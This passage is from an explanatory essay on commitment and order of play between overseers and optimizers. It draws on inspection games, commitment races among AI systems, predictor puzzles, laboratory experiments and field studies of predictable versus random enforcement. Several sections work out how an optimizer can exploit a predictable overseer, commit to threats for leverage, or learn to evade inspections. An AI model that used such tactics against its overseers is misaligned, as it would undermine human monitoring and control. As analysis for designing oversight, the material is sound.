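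They checked these results in simulations with 100 data points and one feature, which averaged 2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class. Each run lasted 50,000 epochs, and the faster side updated 200 times per epoch. When B was 2 and 10 or 50 per cent of cases were positive, both sides had clearly lower losses if the agents led. When 90 per cent of cases were positive, or B was 1, the two equilibria coincided, but both sides generally still did better over a finite run if the agents led.

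In a second set of simulations, with two features, the agents could shift any distance but incurred a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance. When λ was 1, both sides again did better if the agents led. At λ = 20 the gap was smaller, and it disappeared when 90 per cent of cases were positive. The agents in all these runs were learning algorithms, so the results confirm the theory's calculations but don't show that people would learn to lead.

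### When following is costly

In the inspection game, the overseer does much worse by moving second. Suppose the optimizer commits to a violation rate and the overseer learns it before deciding whether to inspect. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the rate is above 20 per cent, the rate under simultaneous play, so an optimizer that violates 19 per cent of the time faces no inspections. On average, the optimizer gains 0.19 and the overseer gets −1.9.

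The table compares this with the regression example, counting the overseer's loss there as a negative payoff.

| Order of play | Regression: overseer | Regression: agents | Inspection: overseer | Inspection: optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer leads | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Simultaneous play | −0.4 | 0.4 | −2 | 0 |
| Other side leads | −0.25 | 0.5 | −1.9 | 0.19 |

Leading doesn't help the overseer in the regression game because the agents push as hard as they can against any rule it announces. In the inspection game, announcing the inspection rate makes the inspected party comply instead of violating.

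Following has the opposite pattern. The more the agents distort their feature, the less weight it deserves, so an overseer that pursues only its own accuracy also makes heavy manipulation unprofitable. But in the inspection game, the overseer's best response to any violation rate below 20 per cent is to do nothing. Following is therefore safe only if the overseer will still want to respond to misconduct when it happens and its response is strong enough to matter to the optimizer.

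The overseer loses less as a follower when inspecting a compliant optimizer lowers its payoff less. If that reduction were 0.1 instead of 1, the overseer would respond to any violation rate above about 2.4 per cent, and as a follower it would lose at most about 0.24.

### Banks that adapt too quickly

A quick response can also hurt overseers that compete with one another. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models a population of banks and a population of loan applicants, where strategies spread if they do better than average. Lenient banks accept applicants who fake their creditworthiness. Strict banks reject the fakers, but also reject creditworthy applicants who don't make an extra effort to look good.

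In one version, 85 per cent of applicants are creditworthy, and a bank gains 20 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. The populations can settle in either of two states. If all banks are lenient, creditworthy applicants make no extra effort and the others fake, and banks gain an average of 9.5 per applicant. If all banks are strict, creditworthy applicants make the effort and the average rises to 17. Couto and colleagues found that 30 per cent of the starting points they tried led to the lenient state when banks adapted as fast as applicants, and 52 per cent did when banks adapted five times as fast.

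Their equations suggest why. Once nearly all the uncreditworthy applicants are faking, banks do better by being lenient as long as more than about 44 per cent of creditworthy applicants are making no extra effort. Those applicants find the effort pointless only if more than 90 per cent of banks are lenient. Fast banks can pass 90 per cent before the applicants have adapted, and then have no reason to become strict. Slower banks stay strict long enough for creditworthy applicants to start making the effort, after which banks do better by being strict.

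Couto and colleagues note that this does not entirely agree with Zrnic and colleagues' results, and suggest that competition among many institutions may explain why. The models also differ in that Couto and colleagues' banks and applicants move toward whatever benefits them at the moment, whereas the slower agents in Zrnic and colleagues' theorem anticipate the overseer's response.

The relative speed of the two sides may also affect only the path to the final outcome. *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows* (2023) reports simulations of a classifier and a population with competing objectives. The final distribution was the same whichever side adapted faster, but the population shifted more along the way when the classifier was slow.

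### Competing to lead

The two sides agree on who should lead in the regression game, but in the inspection game each wants to lead, so each has a reason to revise more slowly than the other. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if the agents could also choose their pace, competing to be slower might prevent them from interacting at all.

The optimizer can also lead by committing to a response instead of an action. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) studies a follower that chooses in advance how it will respond to each of the leader's actions. As the leader learns, it tends toward the action that works best for it given those responses. The nominal leader acts first in every round, but it is adapting to the follower's plan.

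In the inspection game, the optimizer could commit to violating 59 per cent of the time if the overseer never inspects, and every time if it inspects at all. The overseer then does best not to inspect, because it gets −5.9 without inspections and at most −6 with them, even if it inspects constantly. The optimizer gains 0.59, about three times what it gets by committing to a fixed violation rate. It couldn't do this by feigning other payoffs, because it then either complied or violated for certain.

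The optimizer would rather not carry out the threat in this plan. If the overseer inspected constantly anyway, the optimizer would lose 9 each time it carried it out. The optimizer therefore needs a way to bind itself, just as the overseer does when it promises to inspect a compliant optimizer.

### Prediction instead of observation

A party that can predict another's choice can adapt to it before it happens. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who can read an AI agent's source code and predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will do so only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that decides after the release will pay because paying costs less, so the researcher releases the virus. If the agent would refuse in every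 case, the researcher predicts this and doesn't release it.

The researcher acts first in time, but an agent with a fixed policy of refusing is the leader, because the researcher's decision depends on that policy. Soares and Fallenstein use the term policy selection for choosing the best overall plan and then following it, even when another action later looks better. The overseer in the inspection game does the same when it keeps inspecting an optimizer it expects to comply.

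Being the better predictor can be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and an AI agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each side receives its own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows this and writes 9. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

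The human leads here because they can't simulate the agent and so have nothing specific to adapt to. But they need to know that the agent will predict their choice and give way. If the agent's policy is to write 5 whatever it predicts, a human who writes 9 gets nothing, and a human who knows the policy does best by writing 5 too.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

A related puzzle starts from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or both it and a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty.

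Suppose the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's prediction. It can then treat the prediction as a settled fact, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. The predictor can foresee this by reasoning about the agent in general terms, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a less powerful agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have got $1 million.

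*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* models the agent and the predictor as programs that search for proofs. The programs use two sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic and ZFC. ZFC is a stronger set theory that can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The post quotes Gary Drescher's statement of the puzzle and credits an earlier formal model to Slepnev.

In the successful case, the predictor searches proofs in Peano arithmetic without a length limit, and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to some length N. The agent can prove that the predictor will foresee its choice correctly, and therefore that taking one box leads to $1 million, so it takes one box and gets the money.

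In the failed case, the systems are swapped. The agent now has no length limit and can work out the result of the predictor's entire search, but it can't prove from its weaker axioms that the predictor's reasoning is sound. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Both results are proved for these particular programs when N is large enough. They don't show that computing power alone causes the failure, because the failing agent also has the weaker axioms. A commenter on the post adds that taking both boxes is arguably right for an agent that can't tell whether the predictor's axioms are consistent. Neither proof covers trained AI systems, and it is an open question whether such a system would treat a prediction about itself as a settled fact.

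### Commitment races

If each side wants the other to adapt, each has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could lead capable AI systems to make disastrous commitments. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences, and so give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse and make threats when they expect them to work. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out their steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

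Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean earlier in an agent's reasoning, not earlier by the clock. As each agent reasons, it learns about the other and adapts its later choices to the commitments it has discovered so far. Thinking longer is therefore risky, because an agent may discover a commitment that it will then feel compelled to accommodate. But an agent that commits early knows less about what it is committing to. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. They define a fair bargain slightly differently, so each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

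Kokotajlo introduces these as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". The post contains no theorem, and its prediction about AI systems is a conjecture. One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself far more easily than a person can, by altering its own code, and may be less restrained by concern for its reputation.

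Critics reply that a sensible agent wouldn't reward an early commitment. Suppose two parties can share $10 if they agree on a split, and one considers $5 each to be fair. It can accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand brings in less than $5 on average and the other party gains nothing by committing to it. But this deters only parties that foresee the response and have not already bound themselves. A party with a different idea of fairness may also apply the same policy to its own figure, and then both will sometimes get nothing. No one has proved that capable agents would settle on the same standard.

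An agent could also refuse to learn about the other side until it has made its own commitment. In a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver can't be swayed by seeing the other driver throw away the steering wheel, though two blindfolded drivers may still crash. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that this kind of restraint would let superintelligent systems avoid commitment races. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now defends the proposal only as a way to keep small conflicts between commitments from escalating. Another proposal would impose a delay before any commitment became binding, so that the parties could withdraw incompatible ones, but the delay could start new races.

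### An optimizer that foresees how the overseer chooses

In the inspection game, predicting how the overseer chooses its inspection rate is different from predicting individual inspections. Even if inspections are perfectly random, the optimizer can still exploit an overseer that sets its rate according to what it expects the optimizer to do. If the optimizer commits to violating the rules 19 per cent of the time, such an overseer will stop inspecting.

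Suppose instead that the overseer keeps its inspection rate at 0.11 whatever the optimizer has committed to. If the optimizer has committed to violating 19 per cent of the time, holding firm lowers the overseer's payoff by less than 0.01, to about −1.906 from the −1.9 it would get by not inspecting. The optimizer's payoff falls from 0.19 to −0.019, so an optimizer that expects the overseer to hold firm does better to comply.

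Holding firm is much riskier against the optimizer that threatens to violate every time if it is inspected at all. The overseer gets −9.56 if it keeps to its inspection rate of 0.11 and −5.9 if it gives in. But a policy of giving in also invites the threat from optimizers that would otherwise comply. Suppose some share of optimizers have bound themselves irrevocably to the threat, and the rest can predict the overseer's policy before deciding whether to make it. The overseer then does better to hold firm unless more than about 61 per cent of optimizers are bound.

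## Laboratory games on commitment and observation

Whether an overseer gains by holding firm depends on how the other side responds, which experimenters can observe directly. Huck and Müller ran a version of Bagwell's two-firm game with students at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. The payoffs were in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
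|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

As in Bagwell's original game, the leader earns more by successfully leading with S (4.80) than from simultaneous play (3.20). If the signal is noisy, leaders choose C in Bagwell's pure equilibrium but nearly always choose S in van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium.

### A test with noisy signals

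Forty economics undergraduates took part in each of three treatments, half as leaders and half as followers. In one treatment, followers saw the leader's actual choice. In the other two, they saw a signal that was wrong 1 per cent of the time in one treatment and 10 per cent in the other. Everyone kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same partner twice, so leaders could not build a reputation.

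To make the noise believable, Huck and Müller had each leader put a written choice inside an envelope and then draw one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. Followers opened the envelope only after making their own choice.

The table shows how many leaders chose S in each round. The last column covers an extra session with 22 subjects, which Huck and Müller added because play in the 10 per cent treatment was still changing after five rounds.

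| Round | No error (of 20) | 1% error (of 20) | 10% error (of 20) | 10% error, longer session (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| 6 | | | | 8 |
| 7 | | | | 8 |
| 8 | | | | 9 |
| 9 | | | | 9 |
| 10 | | | | 9 |

With 1 per cent noise, 19 of the 20 leaders chose S in the last round. With 10 per cent noise, most leaders started with C, as Bagwell's equilibrium predicts, but moved toward S as they gained experience. Only two people chose C in the last three rounds of the longer session. They said afterwards that C seemed less risky because it ruled out the lowest payoff, 1.60. Huck and Müller conclude that Bagwell's pure equilibrium does not predict how experienced people play. Their published version, from 2000, covers four levels of signal quality instead of three and reaches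 the same conclusion.

Oddly, leaders chose S less often in the last round when followers saw their choice perfectly than when the signal was wrong 1 per cent of the time. Huck and Müller attribute this mainly to boredom. In the treatment without noise, only three of the 23 choices of C came from leaders whom a follower had punished for choosing S. The difference is therefore poor evidence that a little noise helps a leader.

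### Why followers trusted the signal

In the noisy treatments, followers who saw a signal of S responded with C in only 16 of 212 cases. Bagwell assumes that followers already know what the leader will do, but the students did not. In the 1 per cent treatment, leaders chose C 17 per cent of the time, so a signal of C had about a 95 per cent chance of being true. With 10 per cent noise over five rounds, leaders chose C about half the time, and either signal was right about nine times in ten. So followers who trusted the signal made the best choice against the leaders they faced.

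This fits Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's argument in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (2014) that a leader can keep its advantage as long as the follower has some use for information about the leader's choice. A follower usually does, because it can't be certain of the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. Theories of learning don't settle whether the leader keeps its advantage. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer note, almost all the evolutionary and learning processes that Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag examined in Bagwell's game led both sides to play C, but Huck and Müller's students learned the opposite.

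The students' responses still made commitment less valuable than it would have been against perfect followers. Based on the outcomes Huck and Müller report, leaders in the treatment without noise averaged about 4.47 when they chose S and 3.34 when they chose C, so choosing S gained them about 1.13 instead of 1.60. Most of the shortfall arose because followers answered S with C about 10 per cent of the time, even though they could see the leader's choice perfectly.

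### Paying to look

In a 2004 experiment, John Morgan and Felix Várdy tested the other obstacle to observation by making followers pay to see the leader's choice. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders kept the value of commitment when the price was low and lost it when the price was high.

Huck and Müller's payoffs can illustrate why the price of looking matters. Suppose a follower who doesn't look plays S. If the leader chooses C with probability x, looking lets the follower switch to C in those cases, for an average gain of 1.60x. At a price of 0.16, the follower is therefore indifferent between looking and not looking when the leader chooses C 10 per cent of the time. If the follower looks half the time, the leader gets 4.80 from either action, as much as it would with free observation.

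This equilibrium does not exist at prices above 0.80. The leader would have to choose C more than half the time to make looking worth the price, but then the follower would do better to play C without looking. That leaves only the outcome of simultaneous play, in which the leader gets 3.20.

### Followers who punish the leader

Leaders did less well in experiments with more choices. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010) surveys games in which two firms choose how much to produce. People played almost exactly as Stackelberg's model predicts when each player had two actions, but rarely did when there were many possible quantities.

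One likely reason is how much a follower must give up to punish the leader. In Huck and Müller's game, a follower who answers S with C gives up 1.60 to reduce the leader's earnings by 3.20. Hildenbrand describes a 2001 experiment by Huck and others in which the follower gave up much less relative to the leader's loss. Each unit cost 6 to produce and sold for 30 minus the two firms' total output. In simultaneous play, each firm should produce 8 and earn 64. A leader should produce 12 and earn 72, while the follower's best response is to produce 6 and earn 36. If the follower produces 7 instead, it earns 1 less and the leader earns 12 less. This leaves the leader with 60, less than it would earn in simultaneous play.

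The experiment had 134 participants. When partners changed every round, most leaders produced less than 12, and followers typically produced more than predicted. Producing less can be a sensible precaution because it gives the follower less to resent. A leader who produces 10 still earns 70 if the follower responds with its best output of 7, and the follower earns 49 instead of the 36 it would get against an output of 12.

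In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) tested a game in which each side chose among 20 quantities and the follower either saw the leader's quantity perfectly or saw nothing. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their choice, as the theory predicts, but the version published in 2006 reports that their advantage was smaller than predicted.

The followers' behaviour suggests that they were punishing leaders rather than making mistakes. Followers who saw the leader's quantity produced slightly more than their best response, while those who didn't see it tried to predict it and responded optimally to their prediction. If the informed followers had found the calculation difficult, the uninformed ones should have had at least as much trouble. Müller and colleagues suggest that followers considered an equal outcome fair and punished leaders who tried to do better,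 which made leaders more cautious.

People accepted leadership more readily when it benefited them. Hildenbrand describes an experiment by Dorothea Kübler and Wieland Müller in which 120 students set prices instead of quantities. Theory predicted profits of 58 for the leader and 68 for the follower, compared with 53 each if they chose simultaneously. When students changed partners, the median prices in the last five rounds matched the prediction for both leaders and followers.

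The inspection game lies between these cases. If the overseer commits to inspecting, the optimizer's payoff stays at essentially 0, as in simultaneous play, so the optimizer has less reason to retaliate than the follower in the quantity game. A person might still resent an inspection for reasons not included in the payoffs.

### People who could choose when to move

Participants often passed up the chance to move first. Hildenbrand describes a 2006 experiment by Miguel Fonseca and others, in which 70 students playing the role of firms first announced whether they would produce early or late and then chose quantities in that order. Each firm should produce early, because a firm that waits risks becoming the follower. With changing partners, the share of decisions to produce early never rose above 72 per cent, and both firms chose early production in only 55 per cent of cases.

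In a 2005 experiment, one firm had lower production costs, which in theory should make it the leader. Sixty students played for 20 rounds, and a firm could commit early without knowing whether the other would too. The low-cost firm led in 31 per cent of rounds and the high-cost firm in 18 per cent. In the rest they moved simultaneously, usually because both had committed early. Firms that committed early produced, on average, about as much as in simultaneous play, so even those that led made little use of their position.

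### Refusing to look

A follower can weaken a leader by making itself unable to see the leader's choice, as a driver does by wearing a blindfold in a game of chicken. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested whether people would do this. In each of 15 rounds, a proposer and a responder each demanded a share of 100 points. If their demands added up to more than 100, neither got anything. Partners changed at random, and participants could exchange 100 points for about $3.60.

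A responder who sees a demand of 99 does best to take the remaining point. But if the proposer knows that the responder won't look, it can't exploit moving first, and an equal split is the obvious choice. In the main treatment, with 72 participants, responders decided in advance whether to look, and proposers learned that decision before making their demands. At the beginning, fewer than 40 per cent of responders refused to look, but toward the end more than 85 per cent refused.

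| Responder's decision | Proposer's average demand | Responder's average demand | Proposer's earnings | Responder's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Refuses to look | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |

Refusing to look raised the responders' earnings by about half without lowering the proposers', because these pairs usually agreed on an equal split and so wasted fewer points. Responders seem to have learned partly from their results, as those who had earned more by refusing were more likely to refuse again. In the published version, *Do people make strategic commitments?*, Poulsen and Roos (2010) write that this learning came "only after substantial time".

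Refusing to look helps only if the proposer knows about it. In a treatment that hid the responder's decision from the proposer, only 18 per cent of responders refused to look on average. When responders decided after the proposer had chosen a demand, 11 per cent refused. This small difference faded with experience, so which player decided first had no lasting effect.

Poulsen and Roos also show how badly a leader can do by assuming perfect best responses. Such a leader would demand 99 or 100 points. In a treatment where responders always saw the demand, about 22 per cent of them asked for more than the remaining 35 points when the proposer demanded 65, which left both players with nothing. When the proposer demanded 80, about 70 per cent asked for more than the remaining 20. A demand of 65 therefore earned about 51 points on average, and a demand of 80 earned 24.

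### What mistakes do to an inspection rule

The followers in these games departed from their best response perhaps one time in ten when the choice was simple, and more often when they thought the leader was greedy. In the inspection game, if an optimizer facing an inspection rate of 0.11 violated one time in ten by mistake, the overseer's payoff would fall from −0.11 to about −1.06.

Mistakes are probably more common when they make little difference to the person making them, as quantal response models assume. In the usual version, the probability that the optimizer violates at inspection rate p is

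1/(1 + e^(λ(10p − 1))),

where 10p − 1 is what the optimizer expects to lose by violating instead of complying. A larger λ means fewer mistakes. At a rate of 0.11, a violation lowers the optimizer's expected payoff by only 0.1, so even a fairly careful optimizer will often violate.

The table compares an overseer that inspects at a rate of 0.11 with one that knows λ and inspects at the best rate for that λ. The first column gives λ as the chance that the optimizer picks the better of two options when one is worth 1 more than the other.

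| Chance of picking an option worth 1 more | Overseer's payoff at a rate of 0.11 | Best inspection rate | Overseer's payoff at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% (λ = 1) | −4.60 | 0.53 | −0.63 |
| 95% (λ = 3) | −4.13 | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| 99.995% (λ = 10) | −2.65 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| 100% | −0.11 | just above 0.1 | −0.1 |

Inspecting just above the threshold is therefore a poor rule against human optimizers, even if the overseer knows their payoffs exactly. The overseer does much better with a wide margin, which should be widest for the least careful optimizers. It still benefits greatly from commitment, since at every best rate in the table it gets far more than the −2 it would get in simultaneous play between perfect players.

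Mistakes do less harm in the earlier security game with two targets. If the defender guards A 76 per cent of the time, it expects to lose 1.52 when the attacker strikes B, the attacker's best target, and 1.92 when the attacker strikes A by mistake. With its maximin strategy, the defender expects to lose 1.6 in either case, so it can protect itself fully against the attacker's errors by giving up 0.08.

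### Students and stronger opponents

Students differ from a strong optimizer in their goals as well as their ability to calculate. They gave up money to punish leaders they considered greedy, and some apparently changed their choices out of boredom. An optimizer that pursues only its own payoff would do neither, unless it had committed to a threat in advance. In this respect, the experiments probably understate how much a leader could gain against such an optimizer.

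*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that when the follower must pay to see the leader's move, the value of commitment can depend on players making mistakes. Leaders in the laboratory may therefore have kept an advantage that they would lose against a perfect optimizer.

The leader's advantage in Huck and Müller's experiment did not depend on followers making mistakes. With their payoffs, a follower should trust a signal of C whenever leaders choose C more often than the signal is wrong. In the last round of the 1 per cent treatment, one leader in 20 still chose C, five times the signal's error rate. A perfect optimizer that knew how often leaders chose C would also have trusted the signal.

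The experiments provide much less evidence about how a strong optimizer might get around a rule. Participants chose from the experimenters' list of actions, so they could not invent a kind of violation that inspections would miss. They could not predict which chip would come out of the urn. Because partners changed between rounds, they also had little to gain by feigning preferences to mislead a particular leader. The stakes were also low. Huck and Müller's subjects earned about 25 marks on average in a session of roughly an hour, and a follower could lose at most 1.60 by answering S or C wrongly.

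Students may be better stand-ins for the overseer, which is often a person or an organization with limited time and skill. In the two sessions with 10 per cent noise, only 10 of the 31 leaders chose S in the first round. The others had to learn its value over several rounds, in which they met a new partner each time and received a full report of the result. An inspector gets no such report when a violation goes undetected, and lasting damage may occur before the inspector learns which rule works.

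## Field evidence on predictable and unpredictable enforcement

An enforcement agency's records cover only the violations its inspectors find, so a drop in recorded violations could mean that people are obeying the rules more or hiding violations better. Field studies therefore need a separate measure of what people do. Studies have used undercover shoppers in Chilean fish markets, counts of road accidents in the Indian state of Rajasthan, and satellite measurements of air pollution in the United States.

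In all three places, the enforcers followed schedules that they or the researchers had set in advance. The studies compare schedules that differ in how predictable they are, how often inspectors visit, or how many places they cover. They provide evidence on what kind of rule an overseer should commit to, but they don't compare committing to a rule with not committing to one. A fourth study, of factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, comes closer to doing so because it compares random inspections with inspections that officials chose themselves.

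### Timetables that people learn

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service to enforce the 2015 ban in street markets. Inspectors who found a vendor selling hake confiscated the fish and imposed a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

Fish vendors travel in groups, called circuits, that sell in different markets on fixed days, for example in one on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of the study's 106 circuits to receive inspections and randomized the type of schedule. Inspectors visited 39 circuits at the same times every week and 44 on days that changed at random from week to week. Separately, 49 circuits got one visit a week and 34 got two. The inspectors did not know they were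 part of a study.

During the ban, 29 surveyors posed as shoppers and made about 900 visits to stalls, where they tried to buy hake even if none was on display. The table shows how much each treatment reduced the share of stalls that would sell hake, beyond the drop in markets without any treatment. One of the treatments was a consumer campaign, tested alongside the inspections.

| Treatment | Reduction in stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
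|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable inspections | 19.2 | $4.51 |
| Predictable inspections | 6.0 | $13.11 |
| One inspection a week | 16.2 | $4.13 |
| Two inspections a week | 7.0 | $17.79 |
| Consumer campaign | 13.1 | $4.98 |

Unpredictable inspections worked better than predictable ones. If the two were equally effective, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The effect of predictable inspections was too small to distinguish from zero.

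Vendors can quickly learn a fixed timetable, which has the same weakness as a coin toss that the optimizer can predict. Suppose a vendor works four days a week and gets one visit a week. If inspectors choose among those days at random, the chance that the first four visits all fall on the same weekday is 1 in 64. After a month of Tuesday visits, the vendor can therefore be fairly sure that the other days are safe, whereas learning an inspection rate takes much longer.

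The vendors seem to have worked this out. In the second half of the month, they sold more hake and made less effort to hide it in markets and on weekdays where they had not been inspected. They were also more likely to close their stalls where they expected inspectors. Among vendors with the same number of inspections, those who had met inspectors in several markets on different weekdays cut their sales by 9 percentage points more than those who always met them in the same market on the same weekday. This part of the evidence is weaker because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within each circuit, partly for convenience.

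In the United States, the government publishes the timetable for monitoring some air pollution before each year begins, so polluters don't have to learn it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of fine particles in outdoor air. Counties that exceed the limits face costly restrictions on new factories and can lose federal highway money. Many monitoring sites collect the particles on filters that staff have to handle and analyse, so to save money they operate only one day in six. The EPA estimates that this costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The agency chose a fixed cycle because random dates would be harder to administer.

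*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) compared satellite measurements on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 of these sites, in 563 counties, from 2001 to 2013. On average, the air contained 1.6 per cent more particles on unmonitored days, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was about the same on all five unmonitored days and dropped only on the sixth day, when it was monitored.

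Zou did not randomize the schedule, but it is hard to think of another cause for the gap. A six-day cycle moves through the days of the week, so weekly patterns in traffic and work can't produce the gap. Sites that monitored every day had no gap. When a site closed, its gap disappeared, although the official calendar continued.

The gap is much smaller than in the inspection game, where an optimizer that knows the inspection days violates on all the others. One likely reason is that penalties depend on the air quality of a whole county, so a single factory gains little by following the calendar. Counties also have little reason to follow it unless they are close to the limit. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when the previous month's fine-particle level was above the annual standard, and there was no gap when the level was far below it.

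Local governments appear to contribute to the gap. When they expect bad air, they issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10 per cent more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day. But Zou estimates that the monitoring calendar influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap. Factories that can easily change their output may account for more of it. For example, wood-product manufacturers pollute heavily but often run below full capacity, and the largest gaps tended to occur in counties with many of them.

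Zou also used the site closures to check whether polluters had moved their emissions from monitored to unmonitored days. After a site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have run and changed little on the others, compared with sites in the same state that stayed open. Polluters had apparently cut emissions on monitored days without increasing them on the rest. The timetable therefore made the air slightly cleaner one day in six, but it also made the official readings underestimate the year's pollution. This gives overseers a further reason to keep inspection dates secret if they inspect partly to measure misconduct.

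The satellite is an imperfect check on the monitors. It passes over at about 10:30 in the morning and measures the whole column of air above an area ten kilometres across, so it can miss emissions at night or changes close to a single site.

### Inspections that teach evasion

In Chile, two inspections a week seemed to work less well than one. The difference could easily be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would arise 28 per cent of the time if frequency had no effect. But the timing fits with vendors learning. Both frequencies had similar effects in the first weeks, and by the end of the month vendors inspected twice a week were selling more hake than those inspected once.

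Vendors had found two ways to avoid the fine. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind their price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put the fish on ice and told inspectors that it was frozen hake they had caught in August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors seldom fined vendors who said this. Many of the same vendors told the undercover shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without freezers were at least as likely as others to sell "frozen" hake.

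After the inspections began, shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake in uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from an inspected one. In inspected circuits, 7.2 per cent of vendors sold it frozen and 3.2 per cent sold it hidden. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were selling it hidden or frozen. As a result, inspections looked more effective than they were. They reduced open sales of fresh hake by about 18 percentage points but sales of any hake by only 13, a reduction not statistically distinguishable from zero.

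Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak model this as a choice between selling openly and selling with precautions. Let v be the vendor's gain from selling hake, Ω the fine, θ the chance of an inspection as the vendor sees it, c the cost of taking precautions, and g the chance that they work. The vendor expects

v − Ωθ from selling openly, and

v − Ωθ(1 − g) − c from selling with precautions.

Each inspection raises both θ and g, because the vendor learns that inspectors are active and also learns what they overlook. In the simulations, the fine is 18, precautions cost 0.1 and the average gain from selling is 1. A vendor with the average gain who doesn't know how to evade inspectors stops selling once θ exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. If the vendor's precautions work 70 per cent of the time, that threshold rises to 0.9/5.4, or about 16.7 per cent. So learning to evade triples the inspection rate needed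 to deter this vendor. A less reliable test had the same effect in the inspection game, but its reliability didn't depend on how often the overseer used it.

The disadvantage of frequent inspections is temporary in the model. In its simulations, frequent inspections do better at first, worse between about the 12th and 24th periods, and better again once vendors have learned most of what they can. A one-month experiment can't show how long the middle stage lasts in practice. The researchers also didn't specify their tests of learning before they collected the data, so those results should count for less than the randomized comparison of schedules.

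In the United States, monitoring more often seemed to help. At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap between monitored and unmonitored days was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant, even though the schedule was just as public. The EPA doesn't choose these sites at random, however, and Zou did find a gap at the ones far from any daily monitor. The contrast with Chile still makes sense, because a filter collects whatever is in the air, and the people it monitors don't learn better excuses from repeated visits. Frequent inspections can backfire only if they have loopholes. An overseer that finds a loophole should probably close it before paying for more visits, which in Chile would have meant fining vendors for frozen hake.

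The consumer campaign avoided the problem by making violations less profitable. The fisheries service sent letters, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up posters asking people in randomly chosen neighbourhoods to respect the ban. This reduced hake sales by about as much as inspections did overall. Vendors in areas with only the campaign did not hide or freeze their fish, because they had no inspections to evade. Combining the campaign with inspections had no more effect than either one alone.

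Unpredictable inspections and weekly inspections both saved fish slightly more cheaply than the campaign, according to the estimates in the table. The Chilean government still chose to expand the campaign in 2016 and to run similar ones for three other species, because it expected vendors to find more ways around inspections and the inspections to need constant revision.

### Checkpoints in one place or three

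People who know when or where inspectors will come can break the rules at another time or place. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) used a crackdown on drunk driving in Rajasthan to study whether drivers who know where checkpoints are go elsewhere. The main experiment covered 183 police stations in 2011, and the analysis also includes a 2010 pilot with 40 stations. A randomly chosen third of the stations held no checkpoints.

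Each station's police chief ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the best place, on the day of the week the chief thought best. Others moved their checkpoints among the three places on random days. The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 in the evening, one to three times a week, for one to three months. Drivers had hardly ever seen such checks before. At stations outside the crackdown, surveyors found the police running a checkpoint on only 7 of 925 nights.

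The table shows the change in night-time accidents and deaths during the crackdown and the 90 days after it, compared with stations without checkpoints.

| Stations | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
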